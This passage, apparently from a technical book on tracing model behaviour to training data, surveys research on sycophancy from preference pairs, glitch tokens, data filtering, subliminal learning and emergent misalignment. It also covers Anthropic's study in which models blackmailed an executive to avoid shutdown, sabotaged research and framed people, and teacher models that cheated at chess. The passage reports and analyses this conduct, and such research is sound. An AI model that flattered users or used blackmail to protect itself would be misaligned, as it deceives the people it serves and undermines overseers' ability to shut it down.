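Deleting examples is less promising if the cause is spread across a dataset. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They asked models factual multiple-choice questions and challenged correct answers with remarks such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training.

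Nothing in the 260,000 preference pairs obviously teaches a model to give way to the user. A user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs, and both responses comply in each of them. Overall, the preferred responses agree with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% compared with 6.4%).

Blank and colleagues searched for less obvious examples by comparing the model's activations before and after preference training, then finding pairs whose two responses differed in the same direction. In earlier research, dropping the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by this method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, dropping 60,000 made no real difference to the sycophancy. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs, less than 30% of the dataset, were enough to produce the full effect.

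The cause was the choice of models that wrote the responses. In about half of the pairs, a large Qwen3 model had written the preferred response and a small one the rejected response. On the same test, the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on these pairs alone, it was sycophantic 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that training favoured the small model's responses, the rate was 0.6%. They then trained 15 models on responses from other pairs of models, and the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models in each pair accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Training a model only to imitate the preferred responses, without comparing them with the rejected ones, produced less than half of the increase.

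This is a good origin explanation, supported by retraining, although it doesn't list individual examples as responsible. None of the pairs examined contains a statement that a model should give way to users, but training on them together taught the model to do so. The explanation has to refer to how the developers made the pairs and to a training method that amplifies differences between the preferred and rejected responses.

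Blank and colleagues' result applies to a particular training recipe and a particular kind of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three other sycophancy tests on three families of open models, including Olmo 3. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On the test most like Blank and colleagues', Olmo 3's score rose from 60.5% to 63.8%, far less than the rise from 12% to 32% in their study.

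Yang and colleagues challenged the model with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, some with citations, while Blank and colleagues mostly used short objections. A model that already gives way to a detailed false argument has less room to become more sycophantic. Both teams found that preference training slightly *reduced* sycophancy in another model, Tülu 3, whose developers drew the training responses from a varied pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the large and small Qwen3 models, sycophancy more than doubled.

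Human preferences may leave a more localised trace. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human choices between responses. People preferred somewhat more validating responses on average, but ties were common, and the strongest preferences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. In data like these, a filter that checks whether the user is right might identify relevant examples.

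## Collection, cleaning and labelling as causes

Training data attribution takes the dataset D as given and divides responsibility among the examples in it. But D has causes too. Hospitals, website owners and other models produce the records, and developers decide which ones to collect, which to remove and what to use as labels. If W stands for everything there was to collect and C for the collecting, cleaning and labelling, the chain becomes

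**θ = A(D, r), where D = C(W)**

A leave-one-out test edits D directly. Sometimes C or W better explains the origin of a model's behaviour, because a model can learn something harmful from a dataset in which every record is accurate.

### Patients who did well because of their treatment

In the mid-1990s, a large medical research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die than other patients. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues described this episode in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and found the same pattern with a newer method. Their dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died.

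Their model adds up separate contributions from the patient's features:

**risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …**

The model also has ten terms for pairs of features. A doctor can look at a graph of every term, so explaining a decision needs no approximation. If a patient with asthma gets a low score, part of the reason is that the asthma term lowers it.

The pattern arose because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died than average. Suppose that 20% of asthma patients would die if sent home and 5% die in intensive care, while 11% of all patients die. The records contain the 5% and the 11%, so a model that rates asthma patients as low-risk has learned the records correctly. But a hospital deciding whom to send home needs the 20% figure, which isn't in the records.

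An influence function would presumably point to asthma patients who survived. Their records are accurate, but none of the dataset's 46 features records intensive care, so studying those rows might not reveal the cause. Caruana and colleagues could identify it because people knew how hospitals handled asthma. They did not confirm it by experiment, which would have meant withholding intensive care from some patients. They were less sure why chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, and wanted to investigate before changing the model.

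The project's neural networks were more accurate than its simpler models, but the researchers considered them too risky for real patients. The networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could tell what else they had learned. In the readable model, an expert can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it. Whether this improves the model depends on its purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to predict deaths under the care patients actually get.

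### Health costs in place of health need

Many US health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients in the top 3% of risk scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

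A decision explanation of one patient's score would include the previous year's diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race, because the developers had left race out of the inputs.

The bias came from the label the developers had trained the software to predict, which was each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The software predicted these costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination. Because less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, scores that predicted costs accurately understated how ill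 Black patients were relative to White patients.

Deleting records one at a time would not expose this problem, because every record had the same kind of label. Obermeyer and colleagues instead trained two models on the same patients and inputs but with different labels. One predicted total costs, and the other predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the illness model. Because only the label changed, the experiment isolates its effect unusually well.

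They also ran a simulation on the original scores, replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the health gap closed. The Black share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That share would be hard to match with a retrained model, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, while a model has to predict them from the previous year's data.

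Cost was a convenient label because insurers already record it, and it was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used products, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. The developers had partly inherited their label from the industry, much as the Olmo team inherited a tokenizer.

### Tokens without training text

Cleaning can also cause a behaviour by removing data. The best-known examples are *glitch tokens*, vocabulary entries that a model can't handle because they hardly ever appeared in its training text.

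Glitch tokens arise because developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller collection of text. The usual method repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces of text that often occur together, so a string that is common enough in that collection becomes a single token. On the Reddit forum r/counting, where people post ever-larger whole numbers, the user davidjl123 has posted 163,477 times. The programmer and blogger Willison thinks this may be how " davidjl" became a token in OpenAI's vocabulary. *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, a post from early 2023, traced other glitch tokens to the same forum, to the code of an online shop and to logs from games such as Minecraft.

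When users asked GPT-4 to repeat " davidjl", it wrote strings such as "jndl" or "JDL". The likely decision explanation is that the token's embedding gave the model little information about which string to repeat. Training adjusts a token's input embedding when the token occurs in the text. If the token never occurs, its embedding stays near its random initial values or shrinks towards zero, depending on the training settings.

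Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for under-trained tokens in many models. They selected the 2% of each vocabulary whose embeddings looked least trained, then tested each one with prompts that would make an ordinary token very probable. They counted a token as under-trained if the model still gave it a probability below 1%.

| Model | Origin of its tokenizer | Under-trained tokens |
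|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Made for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | Borrowed from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Derived from GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

GPT-J and the early OLMo model used tokenizers that other teams had built from other data, and both had far more under-trained tokens than the models those tokenizers came from. For example, the username SolidGoldMagikarp was under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, which used the same tokenizer. The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison is only suggestive. Land and Bartolo could check more directly with OLMo because its training data is open. They counted how often each token occurred in the data and found that the counts closely matched how well trained the embeddings looked, from the rarest tokens to the most common.

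In this case, the finished weights do contain a clue about the training data. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports about 936 tokens with unusually small embeddings in gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, and infers that its training text probably never included them. Some of these tokens were reserved for special purposes. A small embedding suggests that a token was missing from the training text, but it doesn't show whether a filter removed the text containing it or nobody collected that text. OpenAI has not published enough about its older datasets to settle this for the counting forum either.

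Glitch tokens are still a practical problem. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that changes the trigger by splitting the affected text into different tokens. The model's weights stay frozen, so the untrained embedding remains.

### Retraining under a different filter

A document excluded from the training set has no leave-one-out effect and can't appear in a ranking of training examples. Olmo 3's filters, for instance, dropped web pages that a language detector did not score as English. If the model makes mistakes in Portuguese, scores for the pages it was trained on won't lead an investigator to the Portuguese pages the filters removed.

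Someone who still has a removed document could use the influence formula to estimate the effect of adding it. But they would have to suspect that document first, and the formula is least reliable for large changes, such as restoring an entire language. The direct test is to change the filter from C to C′, train again, and compare

**f(x; A(C(W), r)) with f(x; A(C′(W), r))**

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep a language model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the full dataset and others on filtered versions. To build the filters, they used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 relevant documents. The strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the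 pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage. They trained all the models on 550 billion tokens, so the models with filtered data did not get less training.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

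They also trained models on the full data and then used *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. On the ordinary tests, these models did about as badly as the filtered ones. After further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons, the circuit-broken models soon regained the suppressed knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models also resisted relearning well when trained for up to 10,000 steps on the subject the filter had removed.

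Two models can fail the same question, one because it never learned the answer and the other because later training hid it. A developer who knows each model's training history can predict which is likely to recover. This is one of the clearest reasons to want an origin explanation.

The experiment identifies a category of text as the cause, not particular documents. The strict filter also removed harmless biology text that happened to use the listed terms, and some of that text may have contributed to the unfiltered model's knowledge. Filtering D also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a research abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered model.

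Adding text had less predictable effects than removing it. The researchers wrote false versions of the biology documents, expecting them to reduce the models' knowledge further. Fine-tuning on these often raised the filtered models' scores instead. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

### Text written by another model

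Other models write much of today's training data, and the choice of those models can matter, as it did for Olmo 3's sycophancy. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, called *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up another model's trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the experiment in these steps:

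1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists, without the instruction about the animal.
5. Ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

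When the animal was the wolf, 8.9% of responses from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 mentioned wolves before fine-tuning and up to 50.4% did afterwards, although the student model had trained only on numbers.

Nief and colleagues also located the effect in the student. They had fine-tuned the student with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For cats and eagles, they switched the addition on only at the word "Qwen" in the student's standard system prompt, and most of the effect remained. When they switched it off there and left it on everywhere else, most of the effect disappeared. This gives a tested decision explanation, in which the word "Qwen" and the fine-tuned weights together make the animal a likely answer. The origin explanation has to include an instruction to the teacher that appears nowhere in the student's training data.

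#### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting weights that teacher and student share. A simplified version of the argument uses a teacher that acquired its preference through a small change in its weights. Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + δ. For any input, let **J** be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J·δ. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's, with learning rate η, moves the student's weights by

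**Δ = η (J·δ) J**

The overlap between this move and the teacher's own change is

**Δ·δ = η (J·δ)²**

Because a square is never negative, a small step towards the teacher's output moves the student's weights either partly in the direction of the teacher's change or at right angles to it, whatever the input is about.

With other starting weights, the same lesson can have a different side effect. Take a model with three weights, u, v and w, whose number output is u × v and whose liking for wolves is u × w. All three weights start at 1, and the teacher then has u raised to 2, so its number output and its liking for wolves are both 2. Two students learn to output the number 2 by small steps:

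| Student's starting weights (u, v, w) | Number output | Liking for wolves |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), as for the teacher | from 1 to 2 | from 1 to 1.41 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | from 1 to 2 | from −1 to −1.41 |

Both students output the same number before training, are trained on the same data and fit it perfectly. But training moves u in opposite directions in the two students, so it increases one's preference for wolves and decreases the other's.

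Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models, which suggested that a shared starting point might be necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) showed that transfer can occur without one. The study used small Pythia models with 160 million weights and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The middle column below gives the share of runs in which the student favoured the animal more than every control did. The last column gives the median rise in the animal's probability in those runs, in percentage points.

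| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

In Pythia, then, transfer is much stronger when models share starting weights, but it can occur when they don't. The pattern was less clear in OLMo models with a billion weights, where the median rise was 9.6 points for the same model, 2.1 for models with the same starting weights but different training text, and 3.4 for models with different starting weights but the same text. Many of the strongest Pythia results across models came after long fine-tuning that damaged the student's general language ability, so ordinary training might transfer less.

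#### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile by-product of LoRA. In their experiments it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the student's system prompt changed between training and testing. Without a system prompt in the test, the 50.4% for wolves fell to 12.9%. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. The sensitivity to the system prompt is still a good reason to doubt that every trait transfers reliably.

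The effect goes beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, collected its answers to 11,000 instructions unrelated to counting, and fine-tuned the original model on those answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. In a control run with the same prompts, training settings and seed, the original model wrote the answers, and the student's accuracy was 26.6%. The two runs differed only in which model wrote the answers, so that must explain the gain.

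In another experiment, the teacher model cheated at a computer chess game and wrote lists of numbers. Student models trained on the lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

#### What a reader of the data could find

Someone who read all the number lists would find no mention of wolves. Searching for related words also doesn't help when the data is ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes teachers that paraphrased texts faithfully and still passed on a preference. Training on the paraphrases raised a student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the texts had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when their content contradicted the preference.

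Statistical analysis can reveal a little more than reading the data. Tang and colleagues recorded how often the biased teacher used each number, then randomly generated lists with the same proportions. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. An investigator who compared the teacher's lists with those from an unbiased model could therefore notice that something was odd, but not what, since a surplus of one number does not identify an animal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites methods that use a model's internal responses to find suspicious parts of a dataset. These might catch what a reader can't, at least if the investigator has a suitable model.

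To explain a student's preference fully, an investigator may need the teacher's training data as well as its answers. Tang and colleagues used invented documents to train teachers to prefer bears, and varied where the documents stated the preference. Teachers trained on documents that stated it at the start preferred bears about as strongly as those trained on documents that stated it at the end, but passed on much less of the preference to their students.

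### What dataset documentation can record

Most of these causes are easy to record in documentation. It can list where the records came from, what the label measured, which filters ran and what they removed, and which model wrote a text under which instructions. An investigator who read that the label was next year's costs, or that a teacher model had a system prompt about wolves, would know where to start.

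Published records are often much vaguer. The documentation for OpenAI's *gpt-oss* describes trillions of tokens of text "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge", a cutoff of June 2024, and a filter for hazardous biological knowledge reused from GPT-4o. It doesn't list the documents the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues looked at several leading developers that mentioned such filtering in 2025, and none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. *Deep Ignorance* came with its filter code, data and models, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

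Even a perfect record would not establish what a choice did to the model. Knowing that a filter removed 8.42% of the documents is useful mainly because there is a model trained without the filter to compare against. People also document what they think matters. An exact definition of every feature in the pneumonia records could still have omitted intensive care, because treatment was not one of the features.

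Records can also be wrong. PolyPythia is a set of small models meant to let researchers study the effects of starting weights and data order separately. Tang and colleagues found that the models meant to differ only in their starting weights had not used different seeds for them. They had to train two new models to see how changing the starting weights affects a model when the data order stays the same.

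## Three investigations that followed a behaviour back into training

A developer who notices something odd in a model's behaviour has to trace it back from the output to the training records. OpenAI did this for a model's habit of mentioning goblins, and Anthropic did it for a model's tendency to blackmail people in tests. Researchers at several organisations have studied a third case, in which training a model on one narrow fault makes it misbehave in general. Each explanation has several causal links, and some have much better evidence than others.

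### OpenAI's goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. This seemed harmless, but there was a larger rise with GPT-5.4, and staff then checked where the words appeared.

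ChatGPT mentioned goblins especially often to users who had chosen "Nerdy", a setting that gave it a playful personality through its system prompt. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it ((66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78). The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* made the stronger claim that Nerdy "drove" 66.7% of the mentions. But people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more about fantasy games, and the percentage doesn't show how much of the difference came from their questions and how much from the system prompt.

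The system prompt is part of the input, so this finding belongs to a decision explanation. To find out how the habit had got into the weights, OpenAI examined its reinforcement learning, where one reward signal was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. The resulting explanation has four links:

| Link claimed | Evidence | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other responses to the same task | Whether it favoured the words or a playful style that came with them |
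| The reward made the words more common under the Nerdy prompt | Mentions rose during training | What happens in the same training without the reward |
| The habit spread to responses without that prompt | Mentions there rose by nearly the same proportion | Whether another part of training raised both |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own outputs reinforced the habit | Many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained the words | What happens without those examples |

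If the reward did not depend on creature words, responses containing them would score higher in about half of the datasets, so 76.2% suggests a real tendency. But responses that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, which could explain their higher scores. OpenAI could test this without retraining by replacing only the word "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the response again. Staff later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This fits a reward for whimsical language better than a reward for one word.

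A simple possible explanation for the third row is that training added the same amount, *c*, to the model's score for "goblin" in every context, before scores are converted to probabilities. The odds of the word would then be *e*ᶜ times as high everywhere. If *c* is 0.7, a rare word becomes about twice as common both with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though it was much rarer without the prompt to begin with. A reward that applied only to Nerdy responses could have this effect, because the same weights produce all responses. Some other reward that favoured creature words in general could also have this effect.

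Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would show whether that reward caused the behaviour, but OpenAI has not published such a run. Nautiyal ran a comparable test on a small model and found that removing the rewarded responses made a planted nonsense word less common.

Mentions of goblins fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, which removed a trigger but left the model's weights unchanged. GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause, launched without Nerdy but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. The habit evidently no longer depended on the prompt that first exposed it, and staff had to add an instruction against creature talk to the prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

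For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data with creature words. If the goblins disappear from later models, at least one of these changes probably worked, but we won't know which. OpenAI has not described an internal mechanism, such as a feature that raises the probability of "goblin" both with and without the Nerdy prompt. We therefore learn more from the investigation about where the habit came from than about how the finished model produces it.

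### Anthropic's blackmail study

In 2025 Anthropic tested models in a simulated company where they could read and send emails. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive called Kyle was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in up to 96% of runs, and other developers' models also used blackmail. Anthropic called such behaviour *agentic misalignment* and said at the time that it had seen no evidence of it in real use.

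Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged this behaviour.
2. Other training, such as training for technical ability, had generalised badly.
3. Safety training had gaps, and in situations it did not cover, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining.

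They concluded the third was largely responsible. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, whereas in the blackmail test the model acted on its own through email.

| Link claimed | Evidence | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training did not prepare the model to act with tools | The contents of the training data, and somewhat faster improvement when researchers added tool descriptions | Whether filling this gap alone would have stopped Claude 4's blackmail |
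| Post-training did not create the behaviour | In smaller runs, safety training slightly lowered the rate | The effect of training for technical ability |
| Outside its usual character, the model falls back on other expectations about AI | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI another name | Where those expectations came from |
| The expectations came largely from science fiction | Their resemblance to such stories | The effect of pretraining without the stories |

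The evidence for the second row is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for general readers, describes a scaled-down post-training run that focused on alignment data. The longer study also used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Both experiments are relevant to the first explanation, but neither repeats the training for technical ability that caused the behaviour according to the second.

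Better evidence is that a model could blackmail in over 60% of tests after pretraining and some general fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning of its own. The behaviour evidently didn't need long reinforcement learning. But the fine-tuning examples came from a production reinforcement-learning run, so they could have passed on habits from the model that wrote them, as number lists do in subliminal learning. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model on conversations written by people would remove that possibility.

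The name experiment used a related test, in which the model could sabotage cancer research. Changing the AI's name in the scenario changed only the input, so the result supports a decision explanation. Kutasov and colleagues think the other names detached the model from the Claude character that safety training had shaped. That is plausible, but the rate was still quite high when the AI was called Claude, and changing the name can't show which training text the model fell back on.

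#### Stories and reasons

The researchers then prompted a pretrained model to write stories about AIs that follow Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the principles it wants Claude to follow. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories before general fine-tuning significantly reduced misbehaviour compared with the same fine-tuning alone. Training on a larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

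Other experiments started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted a similar temptation lowered this only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses while giving the model an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about its role and respect established rules. They deleted the instruction before training, so the data contained the ethical reasoning without the request for it. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

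Training the model on three million tokens of advice to *users* about ethical dilemmas worked as well as training it on 85 million tokens of the earlier kind, although the model itself faced no temptation in the examples. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

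Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found other failures in newer models from several developers.

### A remedy does not establish a cause

It is tempting to infer that if good stories cure a model of blackmail, bad stories must have caused it. The regression example shows why this doesn't follow. Dataset A, {(1, 2), (2, 4)}, and Dataset B, {(1, 0), (2, 5)}, both give θ = 2 and a prediction of 6 at x = 3. Suppose the correct prediction is 3. Adding the point (5, 4) to either dataset gives

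**θ = (10 + 20) / (5 + 25) = 1**

and so a prediction of 3. The remedy works equally well for both models, but the original error did not have the same origin in both. Removing the first point would have changed B's prediction and left A's as it was.

Good stories could likewise have reduced blackmail even if a badly designed reward had caused it. Their success is still some evidence for the third explanation, which would have been doubtful if they had made no difference. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the same result was under the rival explanations. Suppose the stories had a 90% chance of helping if the fault came from pretraining and a 60% chance if it came from a reward. Their success then multiplies the odds in favour of pretraining by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which turns even odds into a probability of 60%.

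Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came close to removing the supposed cause and retraining, using models of 6.9 billion weights. They pretrained one model on ordinary web text and another on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. Two further models had the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which described AIs behaving either badly or well. The test questions described a situation and offered a good and a bad action. The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training:

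| Pretraining text | Questions matched by synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

On the first set of questions, removing the discussion of AI to test whether it was a cause (second row) lowered the rate by 14 points, while adding good examples as a remedy (last row) lowered it by 36. Using the remedy's effect to estimate the harm done by the existing text would therefore overstate that harm by a factor of more than two.

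The experiment supports the general idea that text about AI affects how a model expects an AI to behave. It does not isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter also removed factual discussion of AI. The model trained on ordinary text still chose the good action slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Tice and colleagues were able to do only one run for each kind of text, and models this small can't carry out anything like the blackmail scenario.

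After post-training, the model with good examples still did much better than the ordinary one, at 9% compared with 34% when a system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. But the model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary model, which is harder to explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

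### How the explanation changed in the press

Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely learned" its expectations about AI from science fiction. Anthropic's shorter version attributes the behaviour to the pretrained model and to post-training that failed to discourage it, without naming fiction as the source. On X, the company went further, saying it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Leistner, 2026, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*).

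Leistner's headline described this text as stories and called them "responsible". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) has a similar headline, although the article itself expresses doubt that the explanation is complete. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) stayed closer to the company's position, reporting that Anthropic *thinks* the behaviour resulted primarily from such text.

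Journalists therefore didn't invent the link with fiction, but the headlines gave readers little idea of how indirect the evidence was. "Internet text" is also broader than fiction, and could include news reports, essays and research papers about how AI might go wrong.

### Emergent misalignment

The third investigation began with a "totally accidental finding", as Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI told Quanta Magazine. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. One wrote that AIs should rule the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

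Their controls already provide part of an origin explanation. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The effect therefore depended both on the code being flawed and on whether the assistant in the examples was giving people unsafe code or helping them learn about it.

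In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not produce it. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it can't consist only of undoing that training.

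In these experiments, a model told to give bad answers wrote the training examples, which might have passed on traits that a reader would not notice. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, which needs no examples written by another model. Rewarding bad answers still made models broadly misaligned. The researchers infer that training can easily produce this general tendency, perhaps because the model already represents it.

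#### From the training data to a feature, and from the feature to the answer

Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose activity increased the most. They then *steered* the model with each feature by adding its pattern to the activations while the model was writing.

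Of the ten features with the strongest control over misalignment, the most effective was one the researchers named "toxic persona". Adding its pattern to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Some reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for bad answers referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

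This feature joins the two kinds of explanation because it is both an effect of the fine-tuning and a cause of the answers. The active feature can explain why a misaligned model gave a malicious answer, and the bad advice can explain why the feature is so active, since good advice on the same subjects did not have this effect. Retraining by Kowal and colleagues also supports the link from fine-tuning data to behaviour. With insecure code, a model trained on the full mixture of good and bad examples had an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, while a model trained on just the most influential examples scored about ten times as high.

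The toxic persona is only part of the mechanism. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described features that became less active after training on bad advice. Restoring the feature whose activity had fallen most, which seems to represent the usual assistant character, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model. But for many of the features that were best at repairing the misaligned models, suppressing them in the original model caused little misbehaviour. So even inside a network, a change can remove a fault without reversing the change that produced it.

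#### From web pages to the feature

If steering with a feature can make a model malicious before any harmful fine-tuning, the feature must come from earlier training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find out what kind of text it came from. They studied four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion weights:

1. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice and, separately, on good advice. The harmful versions gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, and the others almost never did.
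2. They compared the features of the two versions and picked 126 candidates across the four models, mostly by their descriptions.
3. They steered with each candidate. Of the 126, 25 made a well-behaved model misaligned while its answers stayed mostly coherent. The strongest, in Google's Gemma 3, raised the rate to 62%.
4. They took 23 features that caused misalignment and ranked a million web pages by how strongly each page activated them.

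The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces.

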